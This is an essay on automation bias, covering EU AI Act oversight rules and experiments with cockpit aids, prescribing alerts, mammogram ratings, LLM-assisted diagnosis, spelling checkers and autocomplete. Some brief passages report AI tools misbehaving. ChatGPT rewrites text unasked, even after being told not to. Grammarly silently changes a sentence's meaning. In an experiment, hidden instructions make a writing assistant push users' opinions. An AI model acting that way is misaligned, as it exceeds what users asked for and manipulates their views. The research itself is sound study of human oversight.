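An obvious objection to Article 14 is that warning people about over-relying on a machine doesn't stop them from doing it. Experiments suggest that warnings and training do little to reduce over-reliance. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complained that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will simply add a notice about automation bias and treat that as fulfilling their duty.

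The duty is also hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves bias. Often there is no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's standard, but an overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to the provider's figure. If she lets the result stand, nobody can easily show whether she relied on the tool or used her own judgement.

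Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a notice that changes nothing doesn't satisfy it. Providers control the design of the screen, and the organisations that use the system control workload and training. Experts could examine time stamps to find decisions made too fast for any real check. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the best measure, though they expect regulators to find this too costly to require everywhere.

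For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, Article 14 already requires more than awareness of automation bias. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and an inspector can check whether they did. There are some exceptions for policing and border control.

This reply is convincing as a reading of the law, but its force depends largely on standards that nobody had published when Laux and Ruschemeier wrote in July 2025. Stronger measures might also lead overseers to reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that complying with Article 14 wouldn't settle the matter under the GDPR. Even if a bank trained every clerk to recognise automation bias, the score would still count as the decision if the bank's refusals followed it.

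## Flight simulators and medicine: how automation bias was measured

In the 1990s, Linda Skitka's group at the University of Illinois at Chicago worked with Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center to compare people who had a machine's advice with people who didn't, using a simulated cockpit. The SCHUFA case lacked this kind of comparison.

### An aid that failed twelve times in a hundred

Skitka tested 80 students one at a time, each in front of a screen with four parts. In one part, the student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving circle, which took most of her attention. In another, a small square travelled across a map, and she pressed a button each time it passed a coloured triangle. A third part held gauges that occasionally moved into a red zone, and she pressed the matching button when one did. The last part was blank for half the students and showed the other half messages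 from an automated monitoring aid, which reported events and indicated which button to press.

Eight trials of about eight minutes each contained 100 events in total. The aid handled 88 correctly. It stayed silent on six, and on another six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18. Any press of a button counted as noticing, so a missed event was one to which the student didn't react at all. Both groups had the same gauges and map, and Skitka concluded that the aid itself had made people less vigilant. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

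Even so, the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided students. They gained about eleven correct responses on the events the aid handled well and lost about six on the twelve events where it failed.

Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the silent events as 65%, but they missed an average of 2.44 of the six, which makes their accuracy 59%. The lower figure is probably right, because the averages for the three groups of events add up to 88.67 only if students caught 3.56 of the six silent events.

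The students did not think the aid was infallible. Afterwards they estimated, on average, that it had been right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for each kind of failure. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it had often given wrong directives made fewer, but this doesn't show that distrust prevented errors, because a student who spots a wrong directive is both less likely to follow it and more likely to remember it when answering the questionnaire.

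### A second person, an order and a lesson

Skitka next tried to reduce the errors. Her second experiment used 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. As before, they faced six silent events and six wrong directives. In each pair, the "pilot" worked the joystick and pressed the buttons, while the "co-pilot" watched the same screen and did two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

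Across the experiment, people missed on average 1.85 of the six silent events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the wrong directives. Adding a second person made no measurable difference to either number. Two people who each missed 31% of events independently would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time. Perhaps the joystick and the multiplications distracted both people at once, or perhaps each watched less because the other was watching, which psychologists call social loafing. The European rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match at least avoids having them work as a pair.

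Skitka also varied the instructions. She told some students that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and others that they must. She told a third group that they must check, and also taught them what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of the students in each group also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

Neither the instruction to check nor the word on the screen measurably reduced errors. The group taught about automation bias made fewer commission errors than the group given ordinary instructions (2.59 compared with 3.84), but the lesson did not change omission errors. One plausible reason is that a wrong directive can remind people of the lesson, but they get no such reminder when the automation fails to report an event.

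Skitka found the result encouraging, although students who had just learned about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong directives. Training didn't prevent automation bias here, but it reduced one of the bias's two kinds of error, which qualifies the claim in the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent it. Warnings have had less effect in later experiments with writing tools.

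### Not looking, or looking and discounting

Skitka used her scenario studies to find out whether students had failed to look at the gauges or had discounted them. The text in those studies stated what the gauges showed.

In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated a fire in the first engine and recommended turning it off, but the gauges indicated that the first engine was normal and the second was failing. Each student chose an engine 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges (50%, 80% or 90%) and with the nearest airport close or far away.

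Skitka scored each choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if she followed the gauges. Both sources had the same mix of reliabilities, so a group with no preference between them would average zero. The students averaged 0.01. In similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant, 69 and 61 other students averaged −0.01 and 0.04. In the plane scenario, students usually followed whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable.

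Skitka inferred that commission errors in the flight task came mainly from failing to look at the gauges. If people thought computers more believable than gauges, they should have favoured the computer here too. This is good evidence against a general preference for machines, but the students knew exactly how reliable each source was, which is rather unusual. Someone who has to guess might still trust the machine too much. The average also obscures a split in the plane scenario, where scores clustered on either side of zero because some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

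In the scenarios, students also showed a bias towards acting, whether the computer or the gauges called for it. When the computer recommended shutting down the nuclear reactor and the gauges showed nothing wrong, they leaned towards the computer, with an average of 0.36. When the gauges showed the problem and the computer didn't, they leaned towards the gauges by about as much (−0.38). The aid in the flight task always told people to act, so some of the 3.92 commission errors may reflect this bias rather than deference to a machine.

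In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance. They now attributed commission errors partly to a failure to take in other information and partly to a belief that the aid's judgement was superior, an explanation that the scenarios had seemed to rule out. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) lists this experiment among interventions that have had little success, which seems harsh given the reduction in errors.

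In the 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both kinds of error by how people divide their attention. An operator with several things to do looks less often at whatever the machine usually handles. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so she learns to look even less often. If she notices an error, she starts checking again, but she is less likely to notice one when she rarely checks.

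On this account, a person can also make a commission error while looking straight at the evidence, because her attention can be elsewhere. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people opened all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". This may be why orders to verify did so little, since a student could obey by glancing at the gauge without taking in what it showed.

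### Prescribing with right, wrong and missing alerts

In medicine, the equivalent of the monitoring aid is often an alert that appears when a doctor enters a prescription. Lyell and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained only one drug that was dangerous for that patient, for example because it interacted with another drug or the dose was wrong.

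For three of the patients, students knew they would get no alerts. For another three, the software warned them about the dangerous drug. For the remaining three, it failed to flag the dangerous drug and wrongly flagged a safe one. Students could open a standard drug reference in the program for every patient. The researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that they should trust the reference if the two disagreed.

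Without alerts, students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases. They missed it in 8.3% of cases with correct alerts and in 77.8% when an alert should have appeared but didn't. They withheld the safe drug in 7.4% of cases without alerts, 5.3% with correct alerts, and 64.3% after a false alarm.

Students therefore did worse with software that missed a problem than with no software, as in the cockpit. The size of the effect is less certain, because every missing alert came with a false alarm about another drug. A student who had just dealt with the false alarm may have thought she had found the problem with that patient's list. If so, software that missed problems but gave no false alarms would have done less harm than these figures suggest.

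The students showed strong automation bias even though they had only one task, and neither longer drug lists nor an interruption to calculate a dose made it measurably worse. This is evidence against what many researchers had thought, that automation bias appears only when several tasks compete for attention. The effort of checking may matter instead. Checking a cockpit gauge took only a glance, but a student had to read a good deal to rule out every interaction on a list of eight drugs.

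Some students made the opposite error and overrode correct alerts, sometimes on the grounds that the patient regularly took that dose. As a result, 8.3% of dangerous drugs got through despite a correct alert.

### Suggested ratings for mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, appraises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the scale they use to grade how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system but actually from the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

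The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The very experienced radiologists did much better than the others when the suggestion was wrong, but they still rated most of those images incorrectly.

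Commission errors may reflect a wider tendency to accept advice, whether it comes from a machine or a person. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice impaired their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases. The experiment doesn't cover omission errors, which depend on people expecting a machine to alert them.

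A 2026 study in Sánchez's review does provide evidence on omission errors. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases, with and without AI prompts, while the researchers tracked their eye movements. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong. The researchers chose a set of cases with many AI errors, so the readers faced far more errors than they would at work.

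In ordinary screening, the benefits of AI can outweigh the errors caused by automation bias. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Automation bias may still have led them to miss some cancers that two unaided readers would have found, but they found more overall. The cockpit students had also made new errors with automation but done better overall.

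### A language model with planted errors

The aids described so far produced alerts, directives or ratings, whereas ChatGPT returns a diagnosis in fluent prose. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial of automation bias with ChatGPT. It ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025, with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically.

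Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

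Other physicians, who didn't know which group a participant was in, scored the reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

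These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were right. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, reasoning scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

Twenty hours of training didn't protect these physicians from automation bias, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. As Sánchez points out, that would require a comparable group without the training. Skitka's second experiment had such a group, so it is better evidence on whether teaching people works, even though its instruction lasted only a few minutes.

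*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a different remedy, with 72 AI-trained physicians. They used ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a score averaged from three other language models' ratings. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the confidence interval was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9.

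The traffic light varied from case to case, whereas Skitka's "Verify" appeared next to every directive and so couldn't help anyone decide which one to check. But the traffic light is also another automated system that can be wrong. Three language models may easily detect an error that a researcher has planted in a fourth model's answer, but miss a mistake that all four have learned from similar text. A green light would then give the physician even less reason to check.

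Physicians can also ignore a model that is right. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some physicians may have dismissed correct answers that conflicted with their first impression, but they didn't test this.

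*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial outside the laboratory in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's text. They compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart, and the notes showed no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it can't rule out automation bias when the chatbot was wrong, because a few wrong notes would hardly change the overall pattern.

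### What the medical experiments have in common

The table converts the prescribing errors into success rates, so that higher is better throughout.

| Aid | What people got right | No aid | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing alerts | Caught the dangerous drug | 50.9% | 91.7% | 22.2% |
| Prescribing alerts | Prescribed the safe drug | 92.6% | 94.7% | 35.7% |
| Mammogram ratings, least experienced readers | Gave the correct rating | No figure | 79.7% | 19.8% |
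| Mammogram ratings, most experienced readers | Gave the correct rating | No figure | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Language model | Put the correct diagnosis first | No figure | 90.5% | 76.1%, with half the advice right |

In all three experiments, people did much worse with wrong advice than with right advice, even though they could see other information. The bias therefore affects both students and specialists, whether the advice is a bare alert or a paragraph of explanation.

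The last column does not show that language models mislead people less than the other aids. Its final figure covers both right and wrong advice, and the physicians could choose not to consult the model, while the radiologists saw a rating on every image. The physicians' task also leaves more room for error, because a physician can accept part of a flawed explanation and still name the right disease, while a radiologist who moves one step along a scale has the rating wrong. To compare the aids, researchers would have to give the same people the same cases with the same errors, and vary only whether the advice arrived as an alert, a rating or a paragraph.

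The experiments also differ in how people could check the software's advice. The prescribing students could look up the answer in a reference they knew to be right. The radiologists had only the image, and the physicians had their usual resources but no answer key. Sánchez suggests that this difference may explain why AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis, since no trial in his review tested it.

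The planted error rates, twelve wrong suggestions in forty or three flawed cases in six, are also far higher than a hospital would accept from a working system. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but the results show only how people behave when the aid is wrong, not how often it will be wrong in practice. A hospital needs to know both to judge whether an aid will do more good than harm.

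### How reliable an aid has to be

Let u be the proportion of cases that people get right unaided, a the proportion they get right when the aid is right, and b the proportion they get right when it is wrong. If the aid is right with probability p, its users get on average

p × a + (1 − p) × b

of their cases right. The aid helps if this is greater than u. Subtracting b from both sides gives p × (a − b) > u − b, and therefore

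p > (u − b) / (a − b)

The right-hand side is the break-even reliability. It is the harm of wrong advice (u − b) divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of right advice (a − u), which is the same form as Horvitz's threshold for acting unasked. Automation bias lowers b, so the more readily people follow wrong advice, the more reliable the aid has to be.

For catching dangerous drugs, the prescribing figures give

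(50.9 − 22.2) / (91.7 − 22.2) = 28.7 / 69.5 ≈ 41%

So alerts that caught only half of the dangerous drugs would still have helped these students on average, despite a strong automation bias, because the students did so poorly on their own.

The result for safe drugs is almost the reverse:

(92.6 − 35.7) / (94.7 − 35.7) = 56.9 / 59.0 ≈ 96%

Without alerts, students rarely withheld a safe drug, so the aid had little room to help and could easily make them worse. By this measure, alerts would do more harm than good if they gave false alarms on more than about one safe drug in 28. The true limit may be lower, because the small improvement with correct alerts, from 92.6% to 94.7%, may be due to chance.

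A real system affects both kinds of error at once. If its alerts are either all right or all wrong for a given patient, and withholding a safe drug is as bad as prescribing a dangerous one, the harm of a wrong set is 28.7 + 56.9 = 85.6 and the benefit of a right set is 40.8 + 2.1 = 42.9. To break even, the alerts must be right for 85.6 / (85.6 + 42.9), or about 67%, of patients. If prescribing a dangerous drug is five times as bad as withholding a safe one, that threshold falls to about 49%. Whether an aid with a known automation bias is worth having therefore depends partly on a judgement about which errors are worse.

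The simple formula assumes that the cases the aid gets wrong are no easier or harder than the rest, but in the cockpit study, unaided students did better on the twelve events that the aid got wrong than on the other 88. Calculating the gain and the loss separately for the two groups of events gives a break-even reliability of about 80%. The aid was right on 88% of events, which is why its users did better overall than the unaided students.

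Lyell and colleagues warn that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so making the aid more reliable may not solve the problem. In the formula, b falls as p rises. For dangerous drugs, the alerts would still help on average in the worst case, provided they were reliable enough. If students caught nothing that the alerts missed, b would be zero and the break-even reliability would be 50.9 / 91.7, or about 56%, which a good system should easily exceed.

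If alerts caught 99% of 10,000 dangerous prescriptions and students responded as they did in the experiment, they would miss about 900, compared with about 4,900 without alerts. About 820 of the 900 would get through because a student overrode a correct alert, and only about 80 because no alert appeared. Automation bias would account for about 29 of those 80, since students would have missed about 49 of the 100 prescriptions without alerts even if they had been working unaided. With alerts this reliable, getting people to follow them would prevent more errors than getting people to check for dangers the alerts miss.

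This calculation depends on knowing how reliable the tool is, which users often can't check. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. Researchers who tested it on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily work out these error rates.

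The unaided success rate can also change. In four Polish centres, specialists examined patients' bowels for growths that can turn into cancer. They found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. As Sánchez notes, a different mix of patients might explain some of this drop. But if routine use of an aid erodes people's skill, u falls and so does the break-even reliability. If the prescribing students' unaided rate dropped from 50.9% to 40%, for example, alerts would need to catch only about 26% of dangerous drugs to count as helpful, instead of 41%. A hospital that first measured its doctors' unaided performance after years of use would then credit the aid with making up for a loss of skill that the aid had helped cause.

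## Spelling and grammar checkers

A spelling checker alerts its user much as a prescribing program does, but about words she has already chosen. Early checkers ran only when a writer had finished a draft and asked for a check. By the early 2000s, Microsoft Word checked by default while people typed, and marked possible mistakes with a coloured wavy underline. Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, suspected that only people with stronger English would know when to ignore those lines.

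### An experiment with a business letter

In their main experiment, published in 2005, Galletta and three colleagues asked 65 students to edit a business letter in Word, 37 with the checker on and 28 with it off. They divided the students into stronger and weaker writers at the group's median score on a university admission test.

The letter contained 15 test passages. Five had errors that Word flagged, five were correct but flagged, and five had errors that Word missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out". The researchers counted how many passages of each type were wrong after the student finished. Wrong flags could lead to commission errors, and missing flags to omission errors.

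Word's checker worked as intended on the errors it flagged. The weaker writers left far more of these errors than the stronger ones when the checker was off. With it on, both groups left fewer, and the weaker writers did about as well as the stronger ones.

On the correct passages, the two groups did about equally well with the checker off. With it on, both did much worse, because students followed Word's suggestions to change correct text. Students with higher verbal ability were not measurably less affected.

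Most surprisingly, the stronger writers did worse on the errors that Word missed when the checker was on. They found many more of these errors than the weaker writers did with the checker off, but with it on they left nearly twice as many uncorrected and lost their advantage entirely. Students with an aid in the cockpit study had likewise missed more of the events it did not report than students without one.

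A wrong flag can also lead to a second change. "Multiple regression was run" is a correct sentence about one statistical analysis, but Word underlined "regression" and suggested "regressions". If the writer accepts, the subject becomes plural, so Word correctly suggests changing "was" to "were". The result, "Multiple regressions were run", is grammatical and has no wavy lines, but it now reports several analyses. A reader can't detect the error from the final sentence alone, but the writer can, because she knows how many analyses she ran.

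The experiment was limited to one letter and to students, about 16 in each combination of ability and checker setting. The researchers planted as many wrong flags as correct ones, so, as with the medical experiments, the results don't show whether the checker does more good than harm in ordinary use. The students were also editing someone else's letter, whereas an author might resist a suggestion that changes her meaning because she knows what she meant.

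People relied too much on writing software well before it could draft a letter for them. They followed its wrong advice and overlooked errors it missed, even though every word was already on the page.

### Why strong writers lost their advantage

Galletta's team concluded that the stronger writers relied on the software and stopped looking for errors. In The Daily Northwestern's *Pitt study fails MS Word grammar, spell checker* (2003), Galletta also blamed haste and overconfidence.

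Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) offer another explanation in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*. A strong writer may notice "role-out", feel unsure about it, and take the missing wavy line as a sign that it is right. A weaker writer never notices the word, so the missing line does no further harm. Gadala and colleagues cite a mammography study with a similar pattern, in which computer prompts made only the more able readers worse at detecting difficult cancers.

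If they are right, the strong writer's mistake is to overestimate how much the checker catches. Suppose she thinks "role-out" is as likely to be wrong as right, and that the checker catches a share r of such errors and hardly ever flags a correct word. When no line appears, the probability that the word is wrong becomes

(1 − r) / (2 − r)

Suppose a writer thinks there is a 50% chance that she has used the wrong word, and the checker doesn't underline it. If the checker catches 90% of such errors, the chance falls to about 9%, and she can reasonably move on. But when Graeme Hirst of the University of Toronto tested Word 2007's contextual spelling checker, which looks for real words used in the wrong place, it caught only 20–25% of the errors. Microsoft's *An academic evaluation of the Office 2007 contextual spelling checker* disputes this figure and gives about 40%, based on the company's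 own collection of real mistakes. The chance falls only to about 38% on Microsoft's figure, or about 44% on the low end of Hirst's, so she should still look the word up.

Galletta's experiment measured only the errors students left in the text, so it can't show whether they had stopped looking for errors or had looked and hesitated to correct them. The remedy depends on which happened. Telling writers to read more carefully might help those who have stopped looking, but those who hesitate need to know how much the checker misses.

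Users can see when a checker flags something wrongly, but they are unlikely to notice the errors it misses unless somebody else points them out. Hirst found that Word 2007's flags were almost always right, and he worried that users would extend their trust to the unflagged text: "If Word says it's right then it's right". He thought a checker that wrongly flagged more text might serve them better.

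### The figures in the newspapers

The best-known numbers on this subject come from CNN's *Study*, a 2003 Associated Press story about 33 undergraduates who proofread a one-page letter. Students with higher verbal scores averaged 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it, while those with lower scores averaged 12.3 without it and 17 with it.

These figures suggest that the checker made everyone perform worse, and strong writers much worse. They don't measure the same thing as the 2005 experiment, though, because 16 and 17 are more than the 15 passages the researchers planted. They are also hard to reconcile with the conference paper on the 33 undergraduates. *Cognitive fit and an intelligent agent for a word processor* (Galletta, Everard and colleagues, 2003) reported that the checker generally improved performance and helped students with better English more. The 2005 experiment also included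 33 undergraduates, probably the same ones, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

The Associated Press story gives an example of both kinds of bad advice. The letter said of a candidate, "Bales has proven himself in similar rolls." Word treated "Bales" as a plural and suggested changing "has" to "have", but didn't flag "rolls", which should have been "roles".

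### How readily a checker should flag

Like LookOut, a checker can be set to act only when a probability is above a threshold. With a lower threshold, it catches more errors but also flags more correct words. Microsoft chose a high threshold for Word 2007, and 96% of Word's flags were right. Hirst preferred methods that caught about half of the errors, although half of their flags were wrong. Microsoft replied that people switch off a tool they consider unreliable. It also complained that his test left out very common confusions, such as "its" and "it's", which Word had been designed to catch.

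In a text with 100 errors of the kind Hirst tested, these figures imply that Word would flag 20 to 25 errors and about one correct word, while the alternative would flag 50 errors and 50 correct words. The alternative therefore catches 25 to 30 more errors but raises about 49 more wrong flags. Suppose writers accept every correct flag, find no other errors themselves, and introduce an error whenever they accept a wrong flag. The alternative then leaves more errors than Word if they accept more than about half to three-fifths of its wrong flags. Skitka's students followed 65% of the wrong directives in the cockpit, so an acceptance rate that high is plausible.

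Gadala and colleagues tested whether the best threshold depends on the user and the text. They simulated a checker that highlighted words in red but suggested no corrections, and told their 47 participants that it would sometimes be wrong. Each person edited four passages of about 650 words, an easy one and a difficult one at each of two thresholds. The difficult passages had more words with unusual spelling patterns. At the sensitive threshold, the checker flagged every misspelling but also many correct words. At the specific threshold, it flagged fewer correct words but missed some misspellings. For a given difficulty, the checker made the same total number of mistakes at both thresholds.

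| Per passage | Easy, sensitive | Easy, specific | Difficult, sensitive | Difficult, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings flagged | 13 | 7 | 17 | 10 |
| Misspellings missed | 0 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Correct words flagged | 9 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| Average errors left by participants | 6.79 | 7.47 | 11.6 | 12.0 |

The averages in the last row differ little between settings, but the results varied with the editor's skill and the passage's difficulty. On easy passages, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the specific one. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the better editors did about equally well with both.

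The evidence that ability alone determines the best setting is weak. Gadala and colleagues tested this in eight analyses, and only one was statistically significant (p = 0.040), which could easily be chance. The evidence that ability and difficulty matter together is stronger. Three of four analyses were significant and the fourth narrowly missed (p = 0.052), though all four used the same 47 people.

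Their results also support Galletta's finding about wrong flags. People who did well in a separate dictation test left fewer misspellings across the four passages than people who did badly (23.0 against 36.4), but they spoiled almost as many correct words (7.3 against 7.6). But nobody edited without the checker, so the experiment can't show how many of those words people changed because of the flags.

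When Gadala and colleagues asked participants which version they preferred, the 35 who had a preference were no more likely to pick the one that had helped them. Letting each user choose a threshold, as Shneiderman's control panels would have done, may therefore not solve the problem.

### Underuse and loss of skill

People can nevertheless sense how reliable a checker is. *Automated Assistance and Perceptions of Trust and Confidence*, a doctoral thesis completed at the University of Bath in 2022, reports five experiments in which people judged sentences with help from an imperfect writing aid. They accepted advice more readily from a more reliable aid, even though nobody told them how reliable it was. This is consistent with the result on preferences, because Gadala's two settings produced the same number of mistakes and differed only in the kind of mistake.

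The thesis also found disuse. People rejected too much advice even from a highly reliable aid, and they overestimated their own performance during the task. A later paper from the same research, *Effects of trust and perceived self-efficacy on aided judgement* (2025), also found that participants were overconfident. So a writer who follows some wrong flags may also dismiss correct ones because she trusts her own judgement.

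Long use of a checker might also weaken the skill needed to supervise it. Wei and Nishimoto (2026), in *Differences in Individual Metacognitive Awareness Make Cognitive Offloading Tools a Double-Edged Sword*, gave 88 native English speakers a 50-word dictation without a checker. Participants could then click on their errors to see the correct spellings before repeating the dictation. The researchers classed those who looked up and then corrected few of their errors as having low awareness. In this group, people who used a checker in daily life made 7.74 errors the second time, against 3.00 for those who didn't. In the high-awareness group, the figures were 1.70 and 1.04.

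This is weak evidence that checkers cause bad spelling. Wei and Nishimoto didn't assign anyone to use a checker, and poor spellers have more reason to use one. The difference between the groups was borderline significant (p = 0.050). The measure of awareness also depended partly on the second dictation, so people who did badly on it were more likely to be placed in the low-awareness group.

### From flagging to rewriting

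Checkers have since begun to rewrite text as well as flag it, some more than others. For *From Typos to Tone* (June 2025), staff at Jisc, a British education-technology body, tried three tools on a paragraph with five planted errors, including "differant", "effected" for "affected", and "Participants track" where the past tense was needed. They didn't present the results as a quantitative study.

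In Jisc's test, Word without generative AI flagged two of the five errors in the paragraph and couldn't rewrite a sentence. The free version of Grammarly flagged four and the paid version flagged all five. Both versions also had a generative feature that could rewrite any sentence on request. ChatGPT found all five errors, but it tended to rewrite the text unasked, sometimes even when the testers had told it not to. When they pasted in the paragraph with no instruction, it returned a corrected and more formal version.

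By mid-2025 a writer could still use a checker that worked much like the one in Galletta's experiment, but she could also paste the same paragraph into a chatbot and get back different sentences. For example, "had a look at" became "examined", a change of tone that may affect how readers see her.

Rewriting can change the meaning too. The test paragraph said that future studies "will rewrite larger amounts of the test materials". When asked to make the text sound academic, Grammarly's generative feature wrote that they "will involve a larger set of test materials", which means that the researchers plan to use more materials rather than revise more of them. As with "Multiple regressions were run", the new sentence is good English, and only someone who knows the plan can tell that it is wrong. But Word underlined "regression" and made the change only if the writer accepted it, whereas Grammarly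 included this change with all its corrections in a finished paragraph that she could insert with one click. To find it, she would have to compare the two versions sentence by sentence.

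## Autocomplete that suggests opinions

A researcher who knows her own plan can tell when Grammarly has changed it, but someone asked whether social media is good for society may not have formed an opinion before the software suggests how to finish her sentence. Researchers have tested whether such suggestions change what people write and, more recently, what they think.

An early experiment that dealt only with wording, reported in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020), compared image captions that people wrote with different kinds of predictive text. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and had fewer words that the system hadn't predicted. They also had fewer colour words, according to Harvard SEAS's *Predictive text systems change what we write*. Arnold's doctoral dissertation (2020) found that suggesting whole phrases made people's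 writing even more predictable than suggesting single words, and that phrases with a positive slant led people to write more positively.

This is a reason to test autocomplete on emails written without it, as Gmail's engineers did. If they had counted accepted suggestions instead, they would have credited the software with predicting words that writers used only because it suggested them.

### An assistant with a hidden instruction

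Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied opinions rather than wording in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post, on a mock Reddit page, about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that argued either for or against social media. Its suggestions appeared in grey text about a second and a half after a participant paused, and the participant could accept them word by word with the tab key.

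To bias the assistant, the researchers had the software add an instruction to the participant's text before sending it to the model, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. This didn't work well enough, because when a participant argued strongly for the other side, the model continued her argument. So they inserted another instruction just before her latest sentence. Participants saw neither instruction. Independent raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested, and 62% of its endings for sentences participants had begun, supported the intended side.

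Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided ones to argue that social media is good for society, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The critical assistant moved answers about as far in the other direction.

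The assistants shifted the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another, and the survey answers by about 0.2. Some participants seem to have written a more one-sided post than they would have defended later.

The comparison group had no assistant, so the experiment didn't test whether a neutral one would also change opinions. But such an effect couldn't explain why the two assistants moved people in opposite directions. A more serious weakness is that Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their earlier opinions only at the end, when the assistant had already slightly affected how participants remembered those opinions.

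### Testing, the death penalty and fracking

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues corrected this weakness in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and preregistered both, recording their plans in advance.

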